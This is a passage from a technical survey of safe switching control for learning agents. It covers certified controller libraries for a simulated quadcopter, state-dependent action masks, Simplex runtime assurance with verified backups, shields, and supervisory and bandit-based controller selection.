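In September 2026, Tsai and colleagues used a modern learning method to apply the same idea to a simulated quadcopter. The quadcopter has to fly just over a metre to a new position and hover there. Its controllers all have the same formula but different gains. The library contains all 81 combinations of three speeds of response in each direction (20% slower than the middle setting, equal to it, or 20% faster) and three settings for rotation about the vertical axis. All 81 controllers share a Lyapunov function given by a single matrix P.

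A *deep Q-network*, a neural network that estimates the value of each choice, picks a setting ten times a second. Its inputs are the 14 tracking errors, the previous setting and the progress along the planned path. Tsai and colleagues first trained it to imitate a teacher policy and then let it practise for 60,000 steps, with five random seeds. The reward has no penalty for unsafe behaviour because the certificate makes one unnecessary in the ideal model.

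The ordinary test flights barely test the certificate, because they start with errors of a few centimetres, where V is at most 0.11% of its limit. Since V is quadratic, this is about 3% of the way from the centre of the certified set to its edge. Tsai and colleagues therefore also tested 100 starting states where V was between 5% and 90% of its limit. From each state they flew the quadcopter with the middle setting, with each of the five trained networks, and with random switching, for 700 runs in total. V never exceeded its limit, and the motors never saturated.

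The theorem covers every switching sequence, so these runs mainly test its assumptions. The proof relies on the controller cancelling the quadcopter's nonlinear terms exactly, which requires a matrix to stay invertible and the motors to stay within their limits. Both conditions held in all 700 runs. Tsai and colleagues say that this does not prove the assumption for the whole set, and only a fifth of the runs started at the 90% level. The networks had finished training, so the runs with random switching are the closest to a test of an untrained agent.

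In 40 ordinary test flights, the learned policy reduced the average hover error from 1.33 to 1.09 centimetres, or 17.9%, compared with using the middle setting throughout. This improvement is statistically clear but amounts to only 2.4 millimetres. The quadcopter also arrived 0.009 seconds earlier. The middle setting is a weak baseline, because Tsai and colleagues chose it in advance for its central position. They do not compare the policy with the best of the 81 settings used alone, so some of the gain might come from a better fixed setting rather than from switching.

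A further test, on 40 new flights, made the trained networks keep each choice for longer. When they held each choice for the usual tenth of a second, their hover error was 18.7% below that of the middle setting. With a fifth of a second, they switched 46% less often and the advantage was still 16.6%. With half a second, the advantage was much smaller. The networks had learned to choose ten times a second, without retraining for longer holds, so a network trained with the longer hold might do better. Unlike the dwell times discussed earlier, these holds only reduce switching, and the ideal model is stable without them.

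### The same test without a certificate

Tsai and colleagues also trained a network on their second library, where the search for a common quadratic Lyapunov function had failed. This library also has 81 settings, but their speeds range from 40% slower than the middle setting to 60% faster. The table gives the percentage of runs that were safe and then the percentage that reached the target on time. A run counted as safe if the quadcopter stayed at least 15 centimetres above the ground, moved no more than six metres sideways and tilted no more than 60 degrees.

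| Condition | Middle setting only | Certified library | Uncertified library |
|---|---|---|---|
| No disturbance | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
| Wind of 2 m/s | 100 / 100 | 100 / 82 | 100 / 100 |
| Errors in the model | 100 / 20 | 100 / 22.5 | 100 / 6.5 |
| Sensor noise | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
| Delay of 60 ms | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 2 / 81.5 |
| Combined | 100 / 10 | 100 / 12.5 | 0 / 0 |

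The combined condition includes model errors, wind of 1.5 metres per second, noise and the 60-millisecond delay. With a 100-millisecond delay, no policy was safe, including the middle setting.

When there was no delay, the two libraries were equally safe. In the wind, the network with the certified library missed the deadline in 18% of runs, and the uncertified one missed it less often. The certificate doesn't protect against being late, and it did not prevent larger hover errors when the model was wrong. Among runs that reached the target, the certified network's hover error averaged 5.0 centimetres, compared with 3.9 for the middle setting. Those averages cover different sets of flights, because most runs did not reach the target and stay there.

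The theorem assumes no delay, so the delay result is weaker evidence for the certificate than it appears. A common Lyapunov function tolerates very small delays, but Tsai and colleagues do not calculate whether 60 milliseconds is small enough.

Another explanation comes from the faster settings. On the rail with c = 2, a delay of more than about 0.36 seconds makes the stiff controller unstable even without switching, while the soft controller tolerates about 0.65 seconds.

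A rough calculation suggests that the quadcopter's uncertified library could also have failed without any switching. In the idealised equations, making the whole response 1.6 times as fast has the same effect on stability as making the delay 1.6 times as long. With a delay of 60 milliseconds, the fastest uncertified setting should therefore behave like the middle setting with a delay of 96 milliseconds, close to the 100 at which the middle setting failed. The fastest certified setting should behave like the middle setting with a delay of only 72 milliseconds. These numbers are approximate because the real equations are nonlinear.

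The timing of the failures fits this explanation, since in most of the unsafe runs the quadcopter reached the target on time and broke a limit afterwards. Tsai and colleagues identify setting 80 as the one used for steady flight with the uncertified library, so it would be active during the hover. If the settings are numbered from slow to fast, setting 80 is the fastest in every direction.

Flying each uncertified setting alone with the delay would help distinguish between the two explanations. If every setting survived alone, switching would be the likely cause. The existing comparison shows that perfect results without delay do not reliably predict results with it. The certificate may also have helped indirectly, because the search for a common function ruled out the library with the most extreme gains.

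The comparison doesn't measure how much performance is lost by restricting the agent to certified controllers either, because the uncertified library is not the certified one with extra settings added. Without disturbances, the network using the uncertified library hovered slightly less accurately, with an error of 1.21 centimetres compared with 1.07 for the network using the certified library.

### Earlier quadcopter studies

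This work followed three similar simulation studies from earlier in 2026. In *Deep Q-Learning-Based Gain Scheduling for Nonlinear Quadcopter Dynamics* (2026), the network picks from a table of gains that are each stable, and a dwell time limits how often it can switch. This guarantees stability only if the dwell time is long enough for the gains in the table.

Zahed, Tsai and colleagues (2026), in *Online Reinforcement Learning for Safe Gain Scheduling in Nonlinear Quadrotor Control*, require all the gains to keep the state in the same set, which would be enough for arbitrary switching. However, they prove this for one gain setting at a time and do not report checking that a single P works for the whole table. They keep a dwell time and penalise the agent for leaving the safe set. They show representative flights but do not compare the method with a fixed gain setting. The September study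 supplied the missing check, dropped the penalty and did not need a dwell time.

*Learning over Forward-Invariant Policy Classes* (2026) tests the central claim more directly by running several policies on the same certified gains, including some that don't pick the option with the highest learned value. All of them stayed safe, but their tracking and number of switches varied a great deal. This is what one would expect if safety depends on the library and performance depends on the agent, although this study also holds each choice for a fixed number of steps.

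### Evidence from hardware

All the experiments described so far are simulations. Kumar and Prakash (2025) tested a related method on hardware in *Safe and Optimal Variable Impedance Control via Certified Reinforcement Learning*. They taught a seven-joint Franka arm to hand a stationery organiser to a seated person while avoiding an obstacle. The arm's controller acts like a spring and damper that pull the hand along a planned path. The agent learns the path and how the stiffness and damping should change over time, so it chooses from a continuous family of controllers instead of a finite library.

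The certificate limits how fast the stiffness can rise. For a unit mass, with k for stiffness and c for damping, the condition is that some positive constant α satisfies

c ≥ α and dk/dt + α dc/dt ≤ 2αk.

If the damping is constant, the stiffness can fall at any speed but can grow at a rate of at most 2α. On the rail with c = 0.2, the largest possible α is 0.2, so going from k = 1 to k = 4 must take at least ln 4/0.4 = 3.5 seconds. This is close to the dwell time calculated earlier for switching between the same two controllers. In both cases, damping needs time to remove the energy that the stiffer spring adds.

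Kumar and Prakash rewrite both inequalities as equations by adding a term that can't be negative because it is a square. The agent freely picks the quantity that is squared, and a formula converts that quantity into stiffness and damping. Every random variation the agent tries therefore meets the condition, so there is no need to check each proposed schedule and reject the bad ones.

The learning took place in simulation, with 50 updates of 12 trial runs each, and only the trained policies ran on the real arm. The experiment therefore doesn't test exploration on hardware. In five further motions on the real arm, the tracking errors ranged from about two millimetres to three centimetres along each axis. Kumar and Prakash also set the torque limits to half their normal values. A component that scales down the gains kept the torques within these limits in all five motions. Without it, the torques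 reached the limits in three of the five.

For comparison, Kumar and Prakash turned off the stability condition for the part of the motion after the arm had passed the obstacle. The cost still fell during training, but the gains grew without bound and the hand began to oscillate. The cost depended mainly on accuracy near the obstacle, so it barely reflected what happened later. They describe the resulting motion as unsafe but don't say how many times they ran it on the arm.

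Their certificate covers only motion in free space, although a handover ends in contact with a person. They also claim that the tracking error stays bounded when the model is slightly wrong, but the printed proof requires a very large safety margin. With that margin, the stiffness plus α times the damping must fall throughout the motion. But the learned stiffness rises near the obstacle, and with their α of 0.05, the damping would have to fall at least twenty times as fast to compensate. The successful runs are therefore better evidence of robustness than the proof.

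Other work also builds stability into a continuous family of policies. *React to Surprises* (2025) points out that research on deep reinforcement learning has focused more on how to search a family of policies than on which family to search. *MAD* (2025) designs a family for learning stable behaviour and measures the improvement over the initial stabilising controller.

*Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization* shows how much a simulation can miss. Several of its learned controllers for a cart and pendulum, none of which had a certificate, performed satisfactorily in simulation, but only one worked in the laboratory. Tsai and colleagues report no flights with a real quadcopter, where delay, saturation and model errors would occur together.

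## Letting the permitted controllers depend on the state

A library that is safe for any choice must leave out every controller that is dangerous in any state, which can be more restrictive than necessary. On the rail with c = 0.2, the soft controller does no harm while the mass moves slowly, so the designer could permit it except at speeds where it would let the mass travel too far.

### Two conditions

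The designer gives each state s its own permitted set A(s), which contains the controllers the agent may choose there. Safety then requires a region S of allowed states with two properties:

- In every state of S, the agent has at least one permitted controller.
- From every state of S, every permitted controller leads only to states in S.

If the system starts in S, the agent always has at least one permitted controller, and any permitted controller keeps the system in S. This does not require a single function that decreases in every mode. A library that is safe for any choice is the special case in which A(s) is always the whole library.

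The need for at least one permitted controller is easy to overlook. A state with none satisfies the second condition trivially, because there is no choice that could lead anywhere bad. But the plant keeps moving, and no controller is permitted to act on it.

Suppose the limit on the rail is |x| ≤ 1, the agent decides ten times a second, and the designer forbids only controllers that would break the limit before the next decision. The mass leaves the mark at 1.8 metres per second and the agent keeps choosing the soft controller. After half a second the mass is at x = 0.82. The rule still permits the soft controller, because another tenth of a second under it takes the mass only to 0.96. But the mass is then moving outward at 1.3 metres per second, and either controller would let it pass one metre within the next tenth of a second. The rule therefore forbids both, leaving the agent no permitted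 choice. The stiff controller would have stopped the mass at 0.83 if the agent had chosen it at the start.

### A mask for the rail

A rule that removes controllers from the agent's choice according to the state is a *mask*. To build one for c = 0.2, take the functions from the dwell-time calculation:

W₄ = (v + 0.1x)² + 3.99x² for the stiff controller,
W₁ = (v + 0.1x)² + 0.99x² for the soft one.

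W₄ and W₁ each fall at the rate 0.2W while their own controller is on. The mask permits the stiff controller where W₄ ≤ 3.99 and the soft one only where W₁ ≤ 0.99. Both sets are ellipses that lie within the limit, because 3.99x² ≤ 3.99 and 0.99x² ≤ 0.99 each imply |x| ≤ 1.

The soft ellipse also lies inside the stiff one. Since W₄ = W₁ + 3x², any state in the soft ellipse has

W₄ ≤ 0.99 + 3 = 3.99.

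Let S be the stiff ellipse. The mask permits the stiff controller everywhere in S, so the agent always has a permitted choice there. The stiff controller keeps the state in S because W₄ falls. The soft controller, where the mask permits it, keeps the state in the soft ellipse, which is part of S, because W₁ falls. Every sequence of permitted choices therefore respects the limit, although unrestricted switching between the same two controllers can make the swing grow without bound. Since each controller keeps the state in its own ellipse for as long as it is on, the system has to check the mask only when the agent makes a choice, however long the agent then holds it.

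At x = 0, v = 1.5, W₄ and W₁ are both 2.25, so the mask permits the stiff controller and forbids the soft one. The stiff controller stops the mass at x = 0.70, while the soft one would let it reach x = 1.29.

The mask is slightly too strict. At the mark, it forbids the soft controller at speeds above 0.995 metres per second, but that controller could stop the mass in time from any speed up to 1.16 metres per second.

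### Safe but never at rest

This mask does not guarantee that the mass settles. From x = 0, v = 1.5, the stiff controller brings the state into the soft ellipse after about half a second, at x = 0.59. If the agent then switches to soft, the mass continues to x = 0.91. If the agent switches back to stiff there, the mass returns to the mark at 1.68 metres per second, faster than the 1.5 at which it left. The mask allows all of these choices, and repeating them produces a permanent swing of 0.93 metres to either side.

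A different mask restores convergence. It permits the stiff controller wherever 4x² + v² ≤ 4, and the soft one only in the part of that region where the mass is moving towards the mark. As shown earlier, the soft controller can raise the stiff energy, 2x² + ½v², only while the mass moves away from the mark. No permitted choice therefore raises the stiff energy, and the mass comes to rest at the mark. This mask forbids the pattern that makes the swing grow but allows the reverse pattern, stiff on the way out and soft on the way back, which removes energy fastest.

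However, the soft controller does not keep the mass within the states where that controller is permitted, so the system has to switch it off as the mass crosses the mark. If the system checks only at intervals, the soft controller may keep running briefly after that, which adds energy. Friction offsets this if the checks are at most about 0.13 seconds apart.

### One verified controller is enough

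In the rail masks, the stiff controller is available everywhere in S. As long as one such controller exists, the designer needs to know very little about the others. The *Simplex architecture*, which Lui Sha described in the 2001 article "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity", uses this fact. *Architecture Reference Models for Early Safety Analysis* (Crenshaw, 2008) describes it as combining two algorithms so that the system has the safety of one and the features of the other.

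The architecture has three parts: a capable but unverified controller, a simple, verified backup, and a monitor that decides which of them acts. The unverified controller may be a neural network or, as *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) points out, a human pilot. *Runtime assurance* is the general name for such designs, which check a controller while it runs instead of proving beforehand that it is safe.

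Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the idea with a sorting program. A fast sorting program may contain errors, but checking that a list is in order is easy. The system runs the fast program with a time limit, checks the result, and uses a slow, proven program if the check fails or time runs out. A control command is harder to check because there may be no way to tell whether it is correct, so Sha checks the state it leads to. If the backup controller could still recover from that state, the system carries out the command.

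Sha's real-world example is the Boeing 777. Its normal flight controller is complex, and its secondary one uses the Boeing 747's control laws, which have over 25 years of service. The normal controller should keep the aircraft in states from which the secondary one can stabilise it.

### The switching test

*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state *admissible* if it satisfies every constraint, and *recoverable* if it also belongs to a set of admissible states that the system never leaves while the backup controller is in charge. The monitor must switch to the backup while the state is still recoverable. In *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a set of slides on Sha's article, Foo compares waiting until the state reaches the edge of the admissible set to braking just before the car hits the wall.

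With the stiff controller as backup on the rail, the recoverable set is the stiff controller's ellipse. Every tenth of a second, the monitor predicts the next state under the unverified controller. If that state is in the ellipse, the unverified controller stays on; otherwise, the stiff one takes over.

If the soft controller is the unverified one and the mass starts at x = 0 with v = 1.5, the first rail mask forbids that controller. The monitor lets it run for 0.6 seconds, until the mass is at 0.80 and moving at 1.09 metres per second, and then the stiff controller stops the mass at 0.96. The monitor allows more than the mask because it requires the soft controller to be safe only until the next check, rather than forever.

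If the monitor cannot predict what the unverified controller will do, it can use a margin. On the rail, with a motor limit of four newtons, the mass moves at most 0.2 metres and changes speed by at most 0.4 metres per second between checks. The monitor can shrink the ellipse by those amounts and switch as soon as the state leaves the smaller set.

All this requires knowing the state. Crenshaw applied Simplex to a laboratory testbed where model cars sometimes collided because the vision system located them wrongly. The new design also reported a confidence level for each location, so that other components could stop a car whose position was uncertain.

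### Computing the recoverable set

For linear modes, the recoverable set is usually an ellipsoid, a sublevel set of a quadratic Lyapunov function for the backup. Foo describes how software finds the largest such ellipsoid within the constraints by solving linear matrix inequalities. *Ellipsoidal Set-Theoretic Design of Robust Safety Filters for Constrained Linear Systems* (Pordal, Sharifi and Baniasad, 2025) computes the ellipsoid and the backup together in one convex problem that allows for bounded disturbances and input limits.

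The true recoverable set is usually larger. At the mark, the stiff ellipse allows speeds up to 2.00 metres per second, but the stiff controller can stop the mass within the limit from 2.16. A backup that brakes with the full four newtons can do so from 2.83, and no other backup can do better. That speed is on the boundary of what Korda, Jones and Henrion call the *maximal controlled invariant set*, the same largest safe set that a perfect safety filter uses.

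*Ensuring Safety for Sampled Data Systems* enlarges the set in two stages. The designer first finds a fairly small region that some controller stabilises, then computes a *capture basin*, the states from which the plant can reach that region within a limited time without breaking a constraint. For example, a mass that passes the mark at 2.5 metres per second is outside the stiff ellipse, but 0.17 seconds of full braking brings it inside, at x = 0.37.

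Another option is to compute nothing in advance. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces the proof about the backup with checks while the system runs. In designs of this kind, the system stores the most recent plan it has shown to be safe. If it can't find a safe continuation after the next command, it follows the stored plan. The backup can then be a neural network that sometimes gives unsafe commands, as in the paper's study of collision avoidance between F-16 aircraft. The computation has to finish within every control period, which is difficult on a small processor.

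A recoverable set is only as reliable as the model used to compute it. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha note in *RSimplex* that a physical failure can change the dynamics so that the original design no longer works. If the rail motor loses half its force, a mass that leaves the mark in a state on the edge of the stiff ellipse reaches 1.16 metres, even with the backup on the whole time.

Some supervisors do not compute a recoverable set. In *Stability-Preserving Automatic Tuning of PID Control with Reinforcement Learning*, Lakhani, Chowdhury and Lu (2021) let an agent try settings for an industrial controller. A supervisor switches back to a stable baseline controller as soon as the accumulated error exceeds the baseline's own score. The method needs no model, and the baseline can recover a linear plant from any state as long as the actuator does not saturate. But the test puts no fixed limit on how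 far the plant strays before it recovers, so it addresses stability more than safety.

### When to hand control back

The monitor must take control away from an unsafe controller, but it does not have to return control at any particular time. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) points out that the traditional design never returns it. The system therefore loses its better controller permanently after one bad command. If the monitor instead returns control as soon as it is safe, repeated switching can keep the system from settling.

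In a paper for the 2013 DATE conference, Kloos and Majumdar, in *Supervisor Synthesis for Controller Upgrades*, study an old controller that is safe and a new one that performs better but may break a constraint. Each is stable alone. Their main example has two state variables:

- old: dx/dt = −0.01x + y, dy/dt = −x − 0.01y;
- new: dx/dt = −0.01x + 2y, dy/dt = −0.5x − 0.01y.

The state spirals in along circles under the old controller and along ellipses twice as wide as they are high under the new one. The safety rule requires the old controller whenever the state is about to cross the positive x-axis. A naive supervisor satisfies this rule and uses the new controller the rest of the time, which is 75% of the total, but the state diverges.

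To prevent this, Kloos and Majumdar impose an average dwell time. The functions x² + y² and ½x² + 2y² each fall at the rate 0.02 in their own mode, and neither exceeds twice the other, so the average dwell time must exceed ln 2/0.02 = 34.7 seconds, or about 45 of the supervisor's decision periods.

The supervisor can't delay a switch to the old controller, so it has to compensate by waiting long enough before switching back. The simplest rule keeps the old controller on for 2 × 45 − 1 = 89 periods after each takeover. A less cautious rule counts how long both controllers have run and switches back as soon as the average allows. Both rules need only a counter and guarantee stability no matter when the forced switches happen.

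With the counting rule, the new controller runs only 6.3% of the time. No rule with the same average dwell time could exceed 7/90, or 7.8%. Each cycle has two switches, so it lasts at least 90 periods on average, and the safety rule ends each turn of the new controller within seven periods.

Their second example, a bicycle, looks much better. The preferred controller ran 71% to 82% of the time, which was over 99% of the time it was safe to use, and they found no violations. But this example hardly tests the counting rule. The exact test for two modes in the plane shows that the two closed loops, as printed, share a quadratic Lyapunov function, so they are stable under arbitrary switching and need no dwell time. The dwell time of 0.027 seconds is also based on a decay rate of 17.9, but one component of the preferred loop decays so slowly that no quadratic function can have a decay rate above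 about 2.1.

*Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) also uses an average dwell time to decide when a robot's backup controller may hand control back. An alternative is to base the decision on the state, and return control once the backup's Lyapunov function is well below its limit.

### Chains of controllers

A backup controller needs to work only until another controller can take over. *Sequential composition* carries out a whole task with a series of controllers, each working until the next can take over. Burridge, Rizzi and Koditschek introduced it in "Sequential Composition of Dynamically Dexterous Robot Behaviors" (1999), for a robot that bats a ball with a paddle.

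Each controller has a goal and a *domain*, the set of states from which it reaches that goal safely. One controller *prepares* another if its goal lies inside the other's domain. The designer starts with a controller that completes the task, adds controllers that prepare it, and then adds controllers that prepare those, until the domains cover the states of interest. Among the controllers whose domains contain the current state, the system uses the one fewest steps from the controller that completes the task.

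On the rail, full braking prepares the stiff controller, as in the example of the mass moving at 2.5 metres per second. The stiff controller prepares the soft one, because W₄ keeps falling until the state is well inside the soft ellipse. If the system only moves forward along the chain, it switches at most twice and then converges under the soft controller. The permanent swing described earlier cannot then occur, because it requires switching back to the stiff controller. A disturbance may push the state out of the current domain, in which case the system restarts from an earlier controller.

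In such a scheme, a learning agent can still choose among several controllers that prepare the same successor, or decide when to move forward once the state is in the next domain. Convergence then requires only that the agent can't go back and can't delay forever.

Computing the domains is the difficult part. In "LQR-Trees" (2010), Tedrake and colleagues grow a tree of planned trajectories backwards from the goal. Each trajectory has a stabilising controller and a computed region around it, called a funnel. A new trajectory only has to reach an existing funnel.

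### Shields and action masks

When there are finitely many states and actions, a computer can find the permitted sets by elimination. For example, suppose a cart moves along a track of square cells with a wall at the end. At each step the agent lowers the speed by one, keeps it, or raises it by one, and the cart then moves forward by a number of cells equal to its new speed.

Suppose the speed is three and two cells are free. Braking to speed two avoids the wall for one step but uses both free cells, and the next step must move at least one cell, so it hits the wall. The computer rules out the starting state in two rounds. It first removes every state where all actions hit the wall immediately, including speed two with no free cells. It then removes every state where each action either hits the wall or leads to a removed state, including speed three with two free cells. It repeats the second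 round until no more states are removed.

An agent moving at speed s needs at least s(s − 1)/2 free cells. With speed two and three free cells, it may brake or keep its speed but may not accelerate, because that would leave it at speed three with no free cells, and speed three needs three. Every remaining state has at least one permitted action, because the elimination removed all the states without one.

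A *shield* enforces such permitted sets on a learning agent. Designers often write the requirements in *temporal logic*, a formal language for statements such as "the cart never hits the wall", and an algorithm then builds the shield. Kushwaha and Biron report one study in which agents with such shields learned better than agents without them, but they note that the method needs some prior model of the system to judge which actions are unsafe. For several agents, they write, designers can use one central shield or separate shields for groups of agents.

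An action mask hides forbidden actions before the agent chooses, while other shields replace them afterwards, as a safety filter does. With a mask, the learning rule for options should take its minimum only over A(s′), the set of controllers permitted in the new state s′.

Suppose the earlier five-step hold, which cost 4.095, leads to a state where the mask permits only the stiff controller, with an estimated cost of 8. The estimate for soft in that state is still at its starting value of zero, because the agent can never try it there. With γ⁵ = 0.590, the correct new estimate is 4.095 + 0.590 × 8 = 8.82. If the agent took the minimum over both controllers, it would use the zero for soft and get 4.10, which greatly underestimates the cost.

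Replacing an action after the agent has chosen it causes a different problem. If the agent chooses soft, the shield applies stiff, and the agent records the result under "soft", it learns that soft works well in a state where soft is dangerous. This does no harm in that state while the shield stays in place, but a neural network may carry the mistake over to nearby states where soft is permitted. The agent has also learned nothing that would keep it safe if someone removed the shield.

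Either way, the agent can do no better than the best policy the permitted sets allow. If the safe region is too small and excludes better policies, more training cannot recover them.

### A learned driver with two backups

In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) tested a Simplex design with a neural network on a real wheeled robot. The robot had to follow a path to within one metre, as if delivering parcels along a pavement. It had two verified backup controllers, one that recovers faster and one that can recover from more states.

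They computed the recoverable sets in advance. For each backup, they found an ellipse in which tracking errors shrink for every curvature of the path. They then divided the surrounding states into cells and calculated where all trajectories from each cell could go. They kept a cell if all its trajectories stayed within one metre of the path and entered the ellipse in time. Otherwise, they split it and tried again. The computation took about 100 minutes per backup on a laptop.

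The results depend on curvature, so at run time the monitor keeps only the cells that are safe for every curvature expected ahead. The unverified controller stays on if at least one backup could recover from the predicted state. During a recovery, the system may switch to a faster backup but never to a slower one, so the backups form a short chain.

In 4,000 simulated runs with the same simplified model and a deliberate steering fault, the robot never strayed more than 0.98 metres, even though the monitor looked only one control period (0.05 seconds) ahead. On the real robot, the monitor had to look further ahead. The table shows the real robot's total results on circular paths with steering faults, combining three curvatures and runs with either backup or both.

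| How far ahead the monitor predicts | Takeovers | Violations | Largest deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s | 48 | 27 | 11.4 m |
| 0.25 s | 58 | 36 | 2.3 m |
| 0.50 s | 129 | 3 | 1.1 m |
| 0.75 s | 70 | 0 | 0.7 m |

The proof assumes a robot that responds instantly and does not slip. Looking further ahead compensates for the real robot's delay and slipping, but Jäger and colleagues chose how far to look by experiment, so the safety margin on the real robot is empirical.

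In the final test, the unverified controller was a network trained to imitate a human driver, and the monitor looked 0.6 seconds ahead. In three runs on an urban track, the backups took control three times, for at most 1.05 seconds. The largest deviation was 0.41 metres, and there were no violations. These figures exclude takeovers at the start and end of the track, which Jäger and colleagues attribute to discontinuities there.

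Three runs is a small sample, and the only violations with a 0.5-second prediction occurred with this same pair of backups. Jäger and colleagues also do not report any runs without the monitor, so it is unclear whether the network would have left the pavement. The network did not learn while driving, so the test provides no evidence about exploration.

Their argument for handing control back to the network also has a gap. They do this once the state is well inside the ellipse, and claim that the system is then stable under arbitrary switching because the backup's Lyapunov function is a common one. That function decreases for every curvature while the backup is in control, but it may not decrease while the network is. The rule is still safe because the backup can recover the robot, but the robot might never settle on the path.

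### Timid agents and repeated takeovers

The main practical complaint about backups is that they intervene too early. The monitor checks each command against what the backup could do next, so a weak backup restricts a capable agent. On the rail, an agent that can brake with full force could safely pass the mark at 2.8 metres per second, but with the stiff ellipse the monitor would intervene at 2.0. Sha's answer, as given in Foo's slides, is that the simple controller can generally stabilise more states than the complex one and so does not restrict it. This may be true of a backup built for that purpose, but the rail example shows that it isn't true of every backup.

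Designers can enlarge a small recoverable set. *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems* (2026) criticises earlier backups for guaranteeing only eventual safety over a small region, and designs backups for the largest possible invariant region and for recovery by a deadline. Using several backups also helps. In Jäger and colleagues' simulations, the average deviation at which a backup took over was 0.44 metres with two backups, compared with 0.41 and 0.39 with only one. That gain is small, and the real robot needed a longer prediction, which works against it. When predicting 0.75 seconds ahead, the robot never used the outer 0.3 metres of its allowed deviation.

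Repeated takeovers are a separate problem. If the agent's policy leads into a region the monitor forbids, the agent loses control at the boundary, regains it, heads for the same boundary and loses control again. Hysteresis or a dwell time makes this less frequent but doesn't change the policy. Pordal and colleagues avoid the abrupt switch by mixing the two controllers' commands according to the distance from the boundary. However, Jäger and colleagues warn that conflicting commands can cancel out and that a mixture is hard to prove safe.

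Phan and colleagues address the cause by retraining the learned controller while the system runs, after its commands have triggered a takeover. They tried this on a simulated rover among obstacles and on a controller for an artificial pancreas. Retraining cannot weaken the safety guarantee, because the guarantee does not depend on the learned controller. If retraining succeeds, the backup takes over less often, so the system makes more use of the learned controller.

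## Switching when some controllers may be destabilising

Most of the guarantees so far require a model of the plant. Suppose nobody knows whether a command of +1 newton makes the motor on the rail push the mass right or left. The engineer supplies two controllers, "normal", u = −x − 2v, and "reversed", u = x + 2v. One of them brings the mass to rest at the mark. The other drives it away, eventually multiplying its distance from the mark by about 11 every second.

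This library cannot have a common Lyapunov function, because one of its modes is unstable. The engineer can't remove the destabilising controller in advance without knowing which one it is, so the system has to identify it while running.

### Supervisory control

The supervisors that Morse, Hespanha and Liberzon studied do this by comparing models. Each candidate controller is paired with a candidate model of the plant. A "multi-estimator" uses past inputs and measurements to predict the next measurement once for each model, as if that model were correct (*A least-square method for non-asymptotic identification in linear switching control*, 2024).

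Suppose the mass is at rest at x = 1 and the supervisor starts with the normal controller. After a tenth of a second, the velocity should be −0.09 metres per second if the motor pushes the usual way and +0.11 if it pushes the other way. A measurement of +0.11 favours the second model, so the supervisor identifies the reversed controller as the right one and switches to it without having run it before.

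A single measurement can mislead. *Adaptive Control* (2024), a textbook, warns that a disturbance can trigger an unwanted switch to a controller that performs poorly. The supervisor therefore computes a *monitoring signal* for each model from its prediction errors, and uses a dwell time, hysteresis or both to limit switching. *Supervisory Switching Control of an Unmanned Surface Vehicle* (2017) uses the hysteresis rule

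(1 + h) μ_best ≤ μ_active,

where μ_active is the monitoring signal of the model whose controller is on, and μ_best is the smallest signal. With h = 0.5, the supervisor switches only when the active model's signal is at least one and a half times the smallest.

The real plant rarely matches any model exactly, so designers spread the models over the range of possible plants. *Online Learning for Supervisory Switching Control* (2026) simulates an unstable plant whose gain may lie anywhere from 1 to 40, using 21 models, each with a gain 20% higher than the last. The paper's new algorithm cuts a controller's turn short when that controller is destabilising the plant. In the simulation, which covered only one family of plants, the output strayed less before settling than it did under a conventional supervisor with a dwell time of 0.2 seconds.

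### Discarding controllers without a model

A supervisor can also judge a controller by its results alone. The designer specifies how the closed loop should behave if the controller works, and the supervisor discards the controller once the data contradict that specification. This is called *falsification*.

*Online switching control with stability and regret guarantees* (Li, Preiss and colleagues, 2023) compares its algorithm with a falsification method by Al-Shyoukh and Shamma. That method tries controllers until one stabilises the plant, then keeps it. That controller may be slow or waste energy, because the method stops looking for a better one.

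To find the best controller, the supervisor has to keep comparing the controllers' costs. This resembles the *multi-armed bandit* problem, in which a gambler repeatedly chooses among slot machines and sees only the result of the machine just played. A standard algorithm, Exp3, keeps an estimate of each option's total cost and picks options with lower estimates more often. It divides each observed cost by the probability of having picked that option. If it picks an option one time in ten, the observed cost therefore counts ten times as much, which makes up for the nine times the option went unobserved.

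### Why bandit algorithms fail

Exp3 assumes that costs have an upper limit and that earlier choices don't affect the cost of the current one. Neither assumption holds when the library contains destabilising controllers.

Li and colleagues use the plant

x(t+1) = x(t) + 0.01u(t) + w(t),

where w is a random disturbance. Take a good controller, u = −10x, and a bad one, u = 10x, and ignore the disturbance. The good controller shrinks x by 10% per step and the bad one increases it by 10%. If the bad controller runs for 50 steps from x = 1, it leaves the state at 117. With a cost of x², the good controller then incurs a cost of almost 14,000 in its first step, through no fault of its own. But if the bad controller starts from x = 0.1 and runs for ten steps, x stays below 0.3 and the cost looks negligible.

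A common remedy is to keep each chosen controller for a batch of several steps, so that the effects of earlier choices fade. In Li and colleagues' simulations, the state still grew exponentially when most of the controllers were bad. When only a few were bad, the state had large spikes, because the algorithm kept returning to controllers that had looked harmless when they started from a small state. Without batches, Exp3 failed to stabilise the plant even when most of the controllers were good.

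### Exp3 with a stability test

Li and colleagues' algorithm, Exp3-ISS, adds falsification to Exp3. It treats the controllers as black boxes, so it needs no formulas for them and no model of the plant. It does need at least one controller in the library that satisfies

‖x(t)‖ ≤ κρᵗ‖x(0)‖ + βw

from every starting state, where w now stands for the largest possible disturbance. The constant κ allows for an initial rise in the state, ρ is below one and sets how fast the effect of the starting state fades, and βw is the lasting effect of disturbances. This property is *exponential input-to-state stability*, which gives the algorithm the "ISS" in its name. The designer must supply κ, ρ and β but need not know which controller has the property.

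The algorithm works as follows:

1. Start with every controller in the pool, all equally likely.
2. Pick a controller at random according to the current probabilities and run it for a batch of up to τ steps.
3. After each step, check the inequality, counting t from the start of the batch and using the state at that moment as x(0).
4. If the inequality fails, remove the controller permanently and end the batch.
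5. Otherwise, at the end of the batch, divide the average cost by the probability of the pick and add the result to that controller's total.
6. Make each remaining controller's probability proportional to e^(−η × total), where η sets how strongly costs affect the choice, and start the next batch.

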